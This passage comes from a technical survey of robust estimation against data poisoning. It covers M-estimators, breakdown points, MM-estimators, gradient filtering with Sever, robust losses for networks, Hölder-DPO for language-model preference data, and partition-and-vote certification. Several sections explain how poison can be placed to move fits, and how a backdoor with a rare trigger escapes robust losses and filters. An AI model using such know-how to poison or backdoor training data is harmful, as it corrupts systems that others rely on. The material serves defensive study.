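| Weight w(r) | 1 | 1 up to b, then b/r | (1 − r²/c²)² up to c, then 0 |

The usual constants are b = 1.345 and c = 4.685, which Koller and Mächler (2024) list for a widely used R package in *Definitions of ψ-Functions Available in Robustbase*. With either one, the estimate is 95% as efficient as least squares on clean normal data. Smaller constants give more protection against outliers but reduce efficiency. According to Rousseeuw, c = 3.14 lowers the bisquare's efficiency to 80%.

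At these settings the two scores have almost the same maximum, 1.345 for Huber's and 1.341 for the bisquare, but they differ at large residuals. A residual of four scale units has a score of 1.345 under Huber's loss and 0.29 under the bisquare, and beyond 4.685 units the bisquare score is zero. Statisticians call a score that returns to zero "redescending".

That difference matters when a fixed share of the data is bad. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, place the bad points just above the largest clean one. Huber's estimate then stays bounded as long as more than half the data are clean, but it converges to the wrong value. The bisquare estimate converges to the right value if the bad points move ever further from the clean centre and are few enough. How few depends on the loss and the clean distribution. For normal data with a known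 scale and c = 4.685, their condition works out to less than 46.8% contamination.

In practice the scale must be estimated, and poison distorts that estimate too. Suppose 20% of the data lie far above a standard normal bulk. The median absolute deviation, a standard robust estimate of spread, then converges to 1.38 when the true value is 1. The bisquare's cutoff moves out from 4.685 to about 6.5, so poison at 6, which should have been ignored, has some influence again. Klooster and Nielsen also object that people choose b and c for efficiency on uncontaminated data, then rely on the breakdown point to justify using the estimator at 30% or 40% contamination.

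### Huber's minimax argument

Peter Huber derived his loss in 1964 as the solution to an optimisation problem. Take the gross-error model (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution and H is symmetric about the same centre but otherwise arbitrary. In a large sample of n points, an M-estimate has variance V/n, where

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])².

Huber looked for the score whose largest V over all H is as small as possible.

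With Huber's score, the worst H puts all its mass beyond ±b. Each bad point then adds the maximum, b², to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. Writing Z for a standard normal variable, the worst case is

V(b) = ((1 − ε)·E[ψ(Z)²] + εb²) / ((1 − ε)²·P(−b ≤ Z ≤ b)²).

Setting its derivative in b to zero gives

2φ(b)/b − 2Φ(−b) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the normal density. At ε = 0.1 the solution is b = 1.14, with a worst-case V of 1.49. The median's worst case is 1.94, and the mean's is infinite.

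The model includes a density that is normal between −b and b and falls off exponentially outside. Huber's estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate for this density, so no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance there in large samples. Huber's estimate also has its largest variance, 1.49, at this density, so every other well-behaved estimator has a worst case of at least 1.49.

The common choice b = 1.345 is optimal for ε of about 5.8%. It loses little if the true ε differs, since its worst-case asymptotic variance at 10% contamination is 1.50.

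The weak point is the assumption that H is symmetric. Symmetric contamination makes an estimate noisier without shifting it, whereas a poisoner would put all the contamination on one side. With 10,000 points, 10% contamination and b = 1.14, the worst-case standard error is 0.012, but one-sided poison can shift the estimate by 0.17, fourteen times as much, so variance is the wrong thing to minimise. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal robust M-estimates of location*, extend the argument to asymmetric contamination and minimise a combination of variance and bias.

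### Iteratively reweighted least squares

Because ψ(r) = w(r)·r, the score equation for a regression, Σψ(rᵢ)xᵢ = 0, is the same as Σw(rᵢ)rᵢxᵢ = 0. That is the equation for weighted least squares, except that the weights depend on the answer. The usual algorithm goes round in a loop:

1. Start from some fit and estimate the scale of its residuals.
2. Compute each point's weight from its residual.
3. Solve the weighted least-squares problem.
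4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops changing.

With the scale held fixed, the total loss never rises from one pass to the next. This is because the Huber and bisquare weights both shrink as the residual grows, so the parabola minimised in each pass touches the true loss at the current residual and lies on or above it everywhere else. Huber's loss is convex, so the loop ends at the overall minimum. The bisquare loss is not convex, so the loop ends at a local minimum that depends on where it starts.

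For the ten log incomes from Rousseeuw, with the robust scale of 0.17, Huber's estimate is 10.00 and the bisquare's is 9.96. The mean of the nine ordinary incomes is 9.97. The four-million-dollar income has a final weight of 0.04 under Huber's loss and zero under the bisquare, compared with 1 under least squares.

### One point with leverage

In regression, a point with residual r and covariate vector x has an influence on the coefficients equal to ψ(r)x multiplied by an inverse curvature matrix. Bounding ψ does not bound x, so the influence function is still unbounded.

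Consider a line through the origin, fitted to five clean points with y = x at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and one poisoned point at (10, 0). Let the scale be 1. Least squares gives a slope of 10/110, or 0.09, when the clean slope is 1. Huber's loss with b = 1 does worse. Near a slope of zero, the points at ±2 have residuals above 1, so the cap applies to them, while the poisoned point's residual is small enough to escape it. The score equation becomes

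4 + 2(1 − β) − 100β = 0,

and β = 6/102, or 0.06. The cap has weakened the honest points.

The poisoner can choose the fitted slope. Under Huber's loss with b = 1, the five clean points can pull on the slope with a combined force of at most 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6, while a poisoned point at x = 10 can pull with a force of 10. If the poisoner puts that point at (10, 10k), the fitted slope is within about 0.06 of k, for any large k. A poisoned point at x = 5 could not do this, because its pull is at most 5, less than the clean points' 6. Absolute error, √r², has the same weakness, and *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) gives both it and Huber's estimator a breakdown point of zero in regression.

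The bisquare gives a distant point zero weight only if its residual is large, and the residual depends on the current fit. With c = 4.685, the example has two solutions. At a slope of 1, the clean points fit exactly and the poison contributes the maximum loss, c²/6, for a total of 3.66. At a slope of 0.07, the poison fits fairly well but the clean points fit worse, for a total of 4.01. The slope of 1 is correct and has the lower loss, but reweighted least squares does not compare the two solutions. Starting from the least-squares slope of 0.09, it gives the poison a weight of 0.93 and the clean points at ±2 a weight of 0.72, then converges to 0.07. It converges to the same slope from any start below about 0.37, and to 1 from any start between 0.37 and 1.

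Finding the global minimum would not fully solve the problem either. With two copies of the poisoned point, the correct slope has a loss of 7.32 and a slope near 0.04 has a loss of only 4.14, so the global minimum is no longer at the correct slope. This happens because the scale is too large. If errors of size 1 are normal, residuals of 1 and 2 on the clean points are unremarkable, and a flat line is a reasonable fit. With a scale of 0.1, four clean points would count as outliers from the flat line and only two points as outliers from the true one, so the correct slope would again have the lower loss. A good robust regression therefore needs a robust starting fit and a robust scale, neither of which can come from least squares.

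### Bounded-influence estimators

An obvious repair is to cap the effect of position as well. Mallows proposed multiplying each term of the score equation by a weight that falls as x becomes more extreme:

Σw(xᵢ)·ψ(rᵢ)·xᵢ = 0.

In the example, let w(x) = 1 when |x| ≤ 2 and w(x) = 2/|x| otherwise. With Huber's score and b = 1, the poisoned point then contributes at most 2 in absolute value to the estimating equation, wherever it lies. The equation becomes 10(1 − β) = 2, which gives a slope of 0.80. No single bad point can move the slope by more than 0.2.

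This discards good information whenever a distant point is correct. Schweppe's version divides the residual by the same weight before applying ψ, so a distant point keeps its full influence if it fits well and loses some only if it fits badly. Statisticians call both kinds generalised M-estimators, or bounded-influence estimators.

Bounded-influence estimators such as the Mallows estimator have finite gross-error sensitivity γ*, so εγ* is a meaningful approximation to the worst-case bias for small ε. They still fail against a moderate number of bad points. In the example, two copies of the poison lower the Mallows slope to 0.60. Three copies can exert a total pull of 6, as much as all the clean points together, so the slope is unbounded.

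The tolerable fraction of contamination falls as the model grows. According to Rousseeuw, the generalised M-estimators in use in 1984 had a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. A rough explanation is that clean points spread their pull over p directions, while a poisoner can concentrate on one. Poison then needs only about 1/p of the clean data's weight, so the breakdown fraction ε satisfies ε/(1 − ε) = 1/p, which gives ε = 1/(p + 1). The bound is 33% for a line with an intercept, under 5% for 20 coefficients and 0.1% for a thousand.

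Rousseeuw tested this with 40% contamination, deliberately above the 33% limit. The data were 30 points scattered closely around a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, plus a cluster of 20 bad points around (7, 2).

| Method | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.47 | 5.62 |
| Huber, Mallows and Schweppe | nearly the same as least squares | nearly the same |
| Repeated median | 0.30 | 3.11 |
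| Least median of squares | 0.97 | 2.09 |

The largest residuals from the least-squares line belonged to good points, so deleting outliers based on that fit would have removed the wrong points. The repeated median, which takes medians of the slopes through pairs of points, did not break down, but its error was large.

### S-estimators and MM-estimators

Least median of squares minimises the median squared residual, so it needs a good fit to only half the data. For a single set of numbers, it reduces to the midpoint of the shortest interval containing half of them, whose worst-case shift grows like √ε. Its error also shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/3). Rousseeuw regarded it mainly as a tool for exploring data. He suggested running it alongside least squares and looking at the points responsible for any disagreement.

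S-estimators are a smoother version of the same idea. For each candidate line, an S-estimator finds the scale s at which the average of ρ(r/s) equals half of ρ's maximum, then chooses the line with the smallest s. With the bisquare, this requires c = 1.548. Each bad point contributes at most the maximum of ρ, however far away it is, so bad points cannot drive s to infinity if they make up less than half of the data. In the example with two copies of the poison, five of the seven points lie exactly on the true line, so its scale is zero and the S-estimate of the slope is 1.

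This robustness reduces precision. At c = 1.548 the estimator ignores every residual beyond 1.548 scale units, which discards 12% of clean normal data and gives less weight to much of the rest. Berrendero, Mendes and Tyler (2007), in *On the maximum bias functions of MM-estimates and constrained M-estimates of regression*, put its efficiency at 28.7%. Berrendero and Zamar cite a proof that no S-estimator with a 50% breakdown point exceeds about 35%, so other loss functions can do only slightly better. Retuning the bisquare S-estimator to 95% efficiency lowers its breakdown point to 12%.

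Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, escaped this trade by splitting the work into stages:

1. Compute a fit with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate, without worrying about its precision.
2. Estimate the scale from that fit's residuals and hold it fixed.
3. Starting from that fit, run a redescending M-estimate with a wide cutoff, typically the bisquare with c near 4.685.

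The result, called an MM-estimator, gets its 50% breakdown point from the early stages and its 95% efficiency from the last. It became the default robust regression method in the statistical package S-PLUS.

Berrendero and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions and contamination between zero and the breakdown point, the MM-estimator has a larger maximum bias than the S-estimator it starts from. The table shows the largest possible error in the slope, calculated from their formulas for normal inputs and errors, both with standard deviation 1.

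| Contamination fraction ε | S-estimator (28.7% efficient) | MM-estimator (95% efficient) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 0.20 | 1.65 | 2.42 |

At 10% contamination, an estimator with the highest possible breakdown point can give a slope of zero when the true slope is 1. The MM-estimator's worst error is about 40% larger than the S-estimator's at 1% and 10% contamination, and 47% larger at 20%. A lesser-known relative, the constrained M-estimator, partly avoids this. Like the MM-estimator, it combines a 50% breakdown point with 95% efficiency. Berrendero and colleagues found that its worst error is about equal to the MM-estimator's up to 20% contamination and clearly lower beyond that.

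The errors are large even at 1% contamination, and they do not grow linearly at first. Berrendero and Zamar (2001), in *Maximum bias curves for robust regression with non-elliptical regressors*, prove that the maxbias curve has infinite slope at zero for a broad class of estimators that depend only on the sizes of the residuals, including S-estimators. For normal data the reason is the same as for the shortest half. Tilting the line by t raises the variance of the clean residuals by only t², which a small share ε of poison can offset, so t grows like √ε. The MM-estimator's curve is even higher, so it has no linear bound either.

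A generalised M-estimator has a finite γ*, but its breakdown point falls towards zero as the number of coefficients grows. An MM-estimator keeps its 50% breakdown point in any dimension, but its influence ψ(r)x is unbounded, because a point far out in x with a small residual keeps nearly its full weight. A defender who compared only γ* would choose the generalised M-estimator, which 5% poison can break down in a model with 20 coefficients.

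### Surviving 99% contamination

Some statisticians hold that redescending estimators can survive far more than 50% contamination. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, states that they do not break down "even under 99% contamination", provided the bad points resemble neither the clean data nor one another.

Minimising a redescending loss amounts to finding the peak of a smoothed histogram, with the cutoff c setting the amount of smoothing. Suppose 100 clean points follow a standard normal distribution and 9,900 bad ones are spread evenly between −10,000 and 10,000. A window around the clean centre holds nearly all the clean points, which together contribute about 88 units of height to the bisquare's peak. A window of the same width elsewhere contains about five bad points, which together contribute about two units. The overall minimum is at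 the clean centre, although 99% of the data are bad. The median, by contrast, has a breakdown point of one half regardless of how the bad points are arranged. (Finding the bisquare's minimum is another matter, since a search that starts in the wrong place will stop at some small clump of bad points.)

If the bad points coincide anywhere far from the clean data, 89 of them are enough to move the estimate to their shared value. Together they contribute 89 units and make up 47% of the 189 points involved, which agrees with the condition from Klooster and Nielsen. A poisoner who controls 9,900 points needs fewer than one in a hundred of them for this. The 99% figure therefore applies to scattered bad points and does not hold against an adversary who can submit the same example repeatedly.

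A cluster smaller than 47% can also contain the highest peak of the smoothed density. Tyler simulates data that are 80% standard normal and 20% tightly packed around 5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest peak is near the main group with heavy smoothing but in the 20% cluster with little smoothing, because those points are so close together. For the bell-shaped window Tyler uses, the switch happens at a width of roughly 0.24.

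The breakdown point of a redescending estimator rises towards one half as c grows, even though the estimator comes to resemble the mean. This happens because the formal definition covers only the limit as poison moves to infinity, where it falls outside any window, however wide. For normal data with a known scale, the bisquare breaks down at 33% with c = 1.548, at 46.8% with c = 4.685 and at 49.8% with c = 20. But with c = 20, poison placed a moderate distance out can shift the estimated centre by 0.65 at 10% contamination, against 0.20 with c = 4.685. Tyler accordingly calls breakdown more a descriptive property than an optimality property for these estimators.

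The exchange began with *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005), which examined the familiar argument that nobody can tell good data from bad once the bad are in the majority. Their proof of the 50% limit has the adversary copy half the data exactly and shift the copy far away. If the data are 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and the same three values plus a large λ, no estimator that shifts along with the data can identify which three are real. If one copied value is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, one can construct an estimator that tells the two groups apart. The median breaks down in both cases, so its 50% breakdown point does not follow from the proof alone.

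Davies and Gather (2005), in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, accept Tyler's point about 99% and propose a breakdown point that counts only the kinds of contamination one wants protection from. If these exclude near copies of the signal and other tight clusters, the limit can exceed one half. Their interest is partly in computer vision, where a program may have to find a few points on a line among many random ones. For data poisoning, the contamination considered has to include clusters, because backdoor attacks work by repeating one pattern, so the ordinary limits apply again.

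### First-order estimates under a robust loss

When an M-estimator of the centre of a set of numbers has a bounded score, its influence function has a finite maximum, γ*. On standard normal data with a known scale, γ* is 1.64 for Huber's estimator with b = 1.345 and 1.77 for the bisquare with c = 4.685. The next table compares the first-order approximation εγ* with the exact worst case. The worst poison can lie anywhere far above the data for Huber's estimator, but for the bisquare it lies about 2.1 units above the contaminated estimate, where the score peaks.

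| Contamination fraction ε | Huber: line | Huber: worst case | Bisquare: line | Bisquare: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 1.44 |

The linear approximation underestimates the shift in the estimate by about 10% at ε = 0.10 and by roughly half at ε = 0.40. As with the median, the estimate moves to where fewer clean points contribute curvature. Under Huber's loss, the share of clean data within b of the estimate falls from 82% at zero contamination to 53% at 40%. Under the bisquare loss, points more than 2.1 units from the estimate contribute negative curvature, which makes the estimate even easier to move.

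The loss of curvature also disrupts the correction that worked well for smooth models. For the earlier example of a line through the origin, the table shows the predicted effect of deleting the poisoned point at (10, 0), starting from each poisoned fit. The bisquare prediction starts from its bad solution.

| Loss | Poisoned slope | Influence estimate of the change | Newton step | Actual change |
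|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Huber, b = 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.94 | 0.94 |
| Bisquare, c = 4.685 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 2.32 | 0.93 |

The influence estimate is more than ten times too small under every loss. The Newton step is exact for least squares but overshoots threefold under Huber's loss. In the poisoned fit, the clean points at ±2 have residuals beyond the cap, so they contribute no curvature to the Newton step, although they regain it as soon as the line starts to move back. Reweighted least squares recomputes the weights as the fit moves, so with the poisoned point deleted it reaches the correct slope of 1 under either robust loss.

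## Robust estimation in high dimensions and in neural network training

The bisquare loss and the MM-estimator give robust estimates of one number or a few regression coefficients. A neural network has millions of parameters, and even an average of image features has thousands of coordinates. Applying a one-dimensional robust method to each coordinate separately leaves an error that grows with the number of coordinates.

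### Ordinary in every coordinate

Suppose clean data has d coordinates, each an independent standard normal, and an attacker adds 10% poison, all at the point where every coordinate equals 1. This value is unremarkable in any one coordinate, since about a third of the clean values lie further from the centre. The poison's distance from the centre is √d, which is also the typical distance of a clean point. With d = 10,000, nearly all clean points are between 98 and 102 from the centre, and the poison is at 100.

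The median of each coordinate moves to 0.14, the worst case for 10% contamination. With the same error in all 10,000 coordinates, the vector of medians lies 0.14 × √10,000 = 14 from the true centre. The plain mean does better here, moving by only 0.1 in each coordinate, or 10 in total. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives errors of order ε√d for both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. In this example the geometric median moves by about 11.

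The poison is easy to see when the data are projected onto the diagonal on which it lies. It sits 100 standard deviations out, and the median of the projected data moves by only 0.14. Tukey's median combines the projections in all directions. For normal data its error is of order ε in any dimension, which is the best order any estimator can achieve. Computing it is NP-hard in general, and the alternative that Diakonikolas and Kane describe takes time that grows like 2^d.

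### Filtering by covariance

A faster method is to check for the poison's effect on the variance. If a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by δ, those points must lie, on average, about δ/ε from the clean mean in the direction of the shift, so they add about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance along the diagonal is about 901, compared with 1 for clean data. Standard software finds the direction of greatest variance quickly, even with thousands of coordinates.

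The filter computes the covariance matrix and finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, the filter returns the mean. Otherwise it removes or down-weights the points furthest out along it and starts again. This also removes some clean points, but the proof only requires the filter to remove more poison than clean data. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gives a version for data with thin tails and a known covariance matrix.

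The filter leaves some poisoned points in the data. Those scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean points, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. Only points that push the mean in a common direction matter, and these raise the variance.

The error bound depends on what the defender knows about the clean data:

- If their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's and the covariance is the identity matrix, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε).
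- If the defender knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, the error is of order σ√ε.

Neither bound contains d, but the amount of data each requires grows with d. Ignoring constants, the first requires about d/ε² points and the second about d/ε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is a million points for the first and 100,000 for the second.

No method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of σ√ε. Suppose 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 10. If the 10s are genuine, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. If they are poison, the mean is 0. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. If instead 0.01% of the values are 100, the two possible means are 0.01 and 0, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the unavoidable error only tenfold. The influence function at one fixed clean distribution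 does not show this, because the worst-case distribution changes with ε.

The filter also assumes a bound on the variance of the clean data. If clean data vary widely in some direction, poisoned points can shift the mean in that direction without being detected.

### Sever: filtering gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the filter to gradients, which extends it from averages to trained models:

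1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Remove the examples whose gradients extend furthest in that direction, in either sense.
5. Train again on the rest, and repeat.

At a minimum of the training loss, the training examples' gradients sum to zero. If poison makes up 1% of the data, its average gradient must be 99 times as long as the average clean gradient and point the opposite way. Suppose the clean gradients have a standard deviation of σ in every direction and their average has length 0.1σ at the poisoned minimum. The poison's average gradient then has length 9.9σ, which roughly doubles the variance of the gradients along the direction of the poison's average.

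The theorem has two main conditions. The clean gradients must have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, at every possible parameter value, and the clean sample's average gradient must be close to the true average. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the average gradient of the true clean loss is of order σ√ε, plus any error left by training. The bound is finite and applies to the trained model, as long as training gets close to a point where the gradient vanishes. The loss need not be convex.

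If the clean loss curves upward by at least ξ in every direction, the bound implies that it rises by at most order εσ²/ξ. The earlier formula for untargeted damage, (ε²/2)·gᵀH⁻¹g with g the poison's average gradient, gives the same order. A filter that limits the added variance to about σ² limits the norm of g to about σ/√ε, so the damage is at most about εσ²/(2ξ). The damage grows in proportion to ε, not ε², because the attacker can use more extreme poison when there is less of it.

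In a non-convex network, a small gradient is a weaker result because the parameters could be at a poor minimum. The condition on σ is also hard for a network to satisfy, and the theory needs more data than parameters.

Diakonikolas and colleagues describe Sever as suitable for neural networks but tested it on ridge regression and support vector machines. One test used 4,137 emails, each described by 5,116 features. With 1% poison, the worst attack they found raised Sever's error to 7.3%, against 3% on clean data. Six other defences, each facing attacks that worked well against it, had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. In a drug-activity regression with 10% poison, Sever's squared error was 1.42, against 1.23 without poison and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences.

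With a simpler defence, removing the examples with the highest loss, 1.5% poison raised the error on synthetic data above 30%, because well-designed poison often has a lower loss than the real data once the model has trained on it. Sever can miss such points too. At 3% poison, six of 48 attacks on the spam filter got past two rounds of filtering and raised the error as high as 13.5%. The model classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever did not detect them. After Sever removed the other poisoned points, the model began to misclassify these, and a third round brought the error down to at most 7.4% for all six attacks. The experiments set the number of removed points from the true ε, which a real defender would have to guess.

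### A small share overall, a majority locally

A contamination fraction describes the whole data set, but a flexible model's prediction depends mostly on training examples near the input. Zhao and Wan (2023) show the consequences in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*. They draw 10,000 inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, with labels that follow a sine curve plus standard normal noise. To predict at x, they minimise the Huber loss over the labels of the roughly 1,000 examples whose inputs lie within 0.05 of x.

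The attacker changes labels near 0.25 and 0.75. With 500 altered labels, 250 at each target, about a quarter of the labels in each window are bad and the fitted curve stays close to the truth. With 2,000, the attacker controls 20% of all labels, well below the breakdown point of one half, but more than half of those near each target. The fit then has a large spike at both places.

Zhao and Wan assume that the true curve cannot change faster than a known rate. They replace the fitted curve with the closest one that obeys this limit, which removes narrow spikes and uses the surrounding estimates to fill the gaps. In their tests, this correction worked well against both concentrated and random attacks.

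The correction cannot remove all the effects of poisoning. With d input variables and noise of size 1, an attacker can create a bump of height a and width a by altering about a fraction a of the labels in a region that holds a share a^d of the data. That is about a^(d+1) of the whole dataset, so altering a share s can produce a bump of height about s^(1/(d+1)). Zhao and Wan prove that no method can achieve a better rate for the largest error over all inputs. Leaving out constants, the height for s = 0.001 is about 0.03 with one input variable and 0.53 with ten. The correction also needs much more computation in high dimensions, because it optimises over a grid of inputs. Twenty grid points per variable make 400 points for two variables and about 10¹³ for ten.

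### Robust losses in network training

Guarantees for robust losses in neural networks usually apply to the exact minimum, so it matters how close training gets to that minimum. One example is the β-divergence loss of Ghosh and Jana, which reduces to least squares at β = 0. With normal errors, it multiplies the gradient of an example whose residual is r noise standard deviations by exp(−βr²/2). At β = 0.3, this weight is 0.55 for r = 2 and 0.09 for r = 4. Training alternates between updating the network's weights and updating the noise scale.

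Ghosh and Jana fitted a network with five layers of 50 units to 800 points on a wavy curve. They replaced the noise in some of the labels with errors averaging 20 times the standard deviation of the noise. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, including 0.010 from noise.

| Loss | No contamination | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
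| Huber | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| Bisquare | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| β-divergence, β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| β-divergence, β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The performance of the β-divergence depends heavily on β, and the bisquare is nearly as good as the β-divergence at its best setting. In another test, Ghosh and Jana corrupted the inputs as well as the labels. At 30% contamination, Huber's loss had an error of 0.224, about the same as least squares (0.230), as expected because Huber's loss is weak against leverage. The error was 0.008 for the β-divergence with β = 0.3 and 0.013 for the bisquare.

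Besides the bounded influence function, Ghosh and Jana prove a breakdown point of 50% for 0 < β ≤ 1. Both results apply to an exact minimiser of the loss, but their convergence theorem for the training algorithm guarantees only a stationary point. The breakdown result also covers only bad labels that go to infinity.

The breakdown theorem also assumes that a share 1 − ε of the labels at every input is clean, so poisoned labels are never the majority at any input. Real training sets often have a single label for each input. A network able to fit every label can then reach zero residuals on all the data, including the poisoned points, and that fit minimises both the robust loss and the squared loss. The network in the table had 10,351 parameters for 800 points, yet its error on the better-fitting part of the training data stayed near the noise level. This suggests that it did not memorise the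 labels, and the robust loss's protection depended on that.

Trimmed losses drop the examples with the largest residuals at each stage of training. In linear regression, the exact minimum of such a loss can have a high breakdown point, but Ghosh and Jana note that a comprehensive theory for networks is missing. Their comparison is weak evidence about trimming because, on the wavy curve and three real data sets, the results for least trimmed squares match those for ordinary least squares to every printed digit, so the trimming probably removed nothing. With corrupted inputs, least trimmed squares did worse than ordinary least squares, with an error of 0.659 at 30% contamination.

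When a loss has a fixed maximum, the effect of contamination can be bounded without derivatives. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) starts from the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for each misclassified example and 0 otherwise. A fraction ε of bad examples can change any model's average loss only slightly, so the model with the fewest errors on the poisoned data has an error rate on the clean part at most ε/(1 − ε) above the best model's, or 3.1 percentage points at 3% poison. This holds for any model and any poison, but only at the exact minimum, which is NP-hard to find. The bound also applies only to the training data, so a network that fits every training label, including the poisoned ones, satisfies it and may still do badly on new inputs.

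### Robust preference training

Developers often fine-tune language models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, commonly using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let p be the probability of the recorded preference implied by the model's change from its starting version. DPO pushes the model towards that preference with a strength proportional to 1 − p, so a flipped label with p near 0 produces the strongest push. The influence of such a label is bounded but does not return to zero as p approaches 0.

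*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a loss that multiplies the influence by p^γ, usually with γ = 2.

| Probability p of the recorded preference | DPO: 1 − p | Hölder-DPO: p²(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Hölder-DPO was tested on several data sets with between 10% and 40% of the labels flipped. At 40%, GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's responses to reference answers 63.1% of the time after Hölder-DPO training and 58.0% after DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 64.7% and 60.2%. The method also estimates the share of flipped labels and identifies pairs whose labels were probably flipped. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it estimated the share at 24% with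 γ = 2, and 93% of the pairs it identified were flipped. With γ = 6, it estimated 41%, but only 83% of the pairs it identified were flipped.

The guarantee is that the influence function falls to zero for the most implausible flips, at the exact optimum and where the Hessian is positive definite. This is a first-order result, and Fujisawa and colleagues note that it omits terms of order ε², which are not small at 40% contamination. The good results at that level are therefore experimental and do not follow from the theorem. Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that the correct model would give flipped pairs a probability near zero. This fails when two responses are about equally good, and a careful attacker would choose such pairs.

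Training starts from the reference model, where p is 0.5 for every pair, so clean and flipped pairs have equal weight in the gradient at first. The loss can separate them only after the clean majority has changed the model.

### Poison that fits and valid examples that don't

The losses above reduce the weight of examples that the model fits badly, and Sever removes examples with large gradients in a common direction. A backdoor with a rare trigger can escape both. No clean example contradicts the backdoor, so the model learns the poisoned examples, and their loss and gradients shrink. Under Hölder-DPO, p rises towards 1 for the poisoned pairs, as it does for good data. Sever's guarantee concerns the average clean loss, which a backdoor need not change, so the guarantee can hold while the backdoor works.

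Defenders can reply that much contamination, such as careless labels and faulty measurements, contradicts the clean data. Robust training reduces the effect of these errors without anyone having to find them. Repeated filtering helps when some poisoned points mask others, as in the spam test. Influence scores can help once someone has triggered a backdoor, but none of these methods protects against an unnoticed backdoor that fits well.

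Robust methods can also discard valid but unusual examples. Lecué and Lerasle mention frauds, tumours in medical images and the ozone hole as outliers that were the most important data. In the example with 99% zeros and 1% tens, discarding the tens is correct if they are poison but a mistake if they come from patients with a rare disease.

Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in a widely used Anthropic preference data set were wrong. Many of the pairs their method removed involved harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both responses gave the information and the rankings were inconsistent. Removing the flagged pairs raised the average win rate, as judged by GPT-4, for every training method they tried. However, it also removed some of the data on harmful requests, where a developer would most want good examples, and an average win rate would barely reflect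 that loss.

One response is to have people inspect and relabel the down-weighted examples. Another is to judge outliers relative to the task. Lecué and Lerasle warn against cleaning data before choosing a model, since a point can be harmful for one estimate and informative for another. Sever addresses this concern by identifying outliers from the gradients of the task's loss, but a small valid group that follows its own rule can still produce large gradients in a common direction, as poison does.

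Lecué and Lerasle's own method, median-of-means, splits the data into blocks, averages the loss within each block and uses the median of the averages. A single bad point can ruin a block, so the method fails once half the blocks contain bad points. They also redefine breakdown as the number of outliers at which the estimator loses its normal accuracy, which is of order σ²d for d coefficients and noise variance σ². With σ = 1 and d = 1,000, that is about a thousand points, or 0.1% of a sample of a million, far below the 50% contamination at which a classical high-breakdown estimator can be moved without limit.

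### Partition and vote

Partitioning the training data and taking a majority vote can also protect a network, without any assumption about its loss. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k parts, train a separate classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the construction as using a fixed hash function to assign each example to a part based on its content, and a deterministic training procedure.

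Adding or deleting one example therefore changes one part and at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If the leading class has 700 of 1,000 votes and the runner-up 200, it takes at least 250 insertions or deletions to change the prediction. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, since the altered version may land in a different part.

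This is a finite bound for the classifiers as trained. It doesn't require derivatives, convexity or an exact minimum, and the defender can compute it for each test input by counting votes. It certifies that the prediction is the one the clean data would have produced, but that prediction may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the bound also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool a system trained on clean data.

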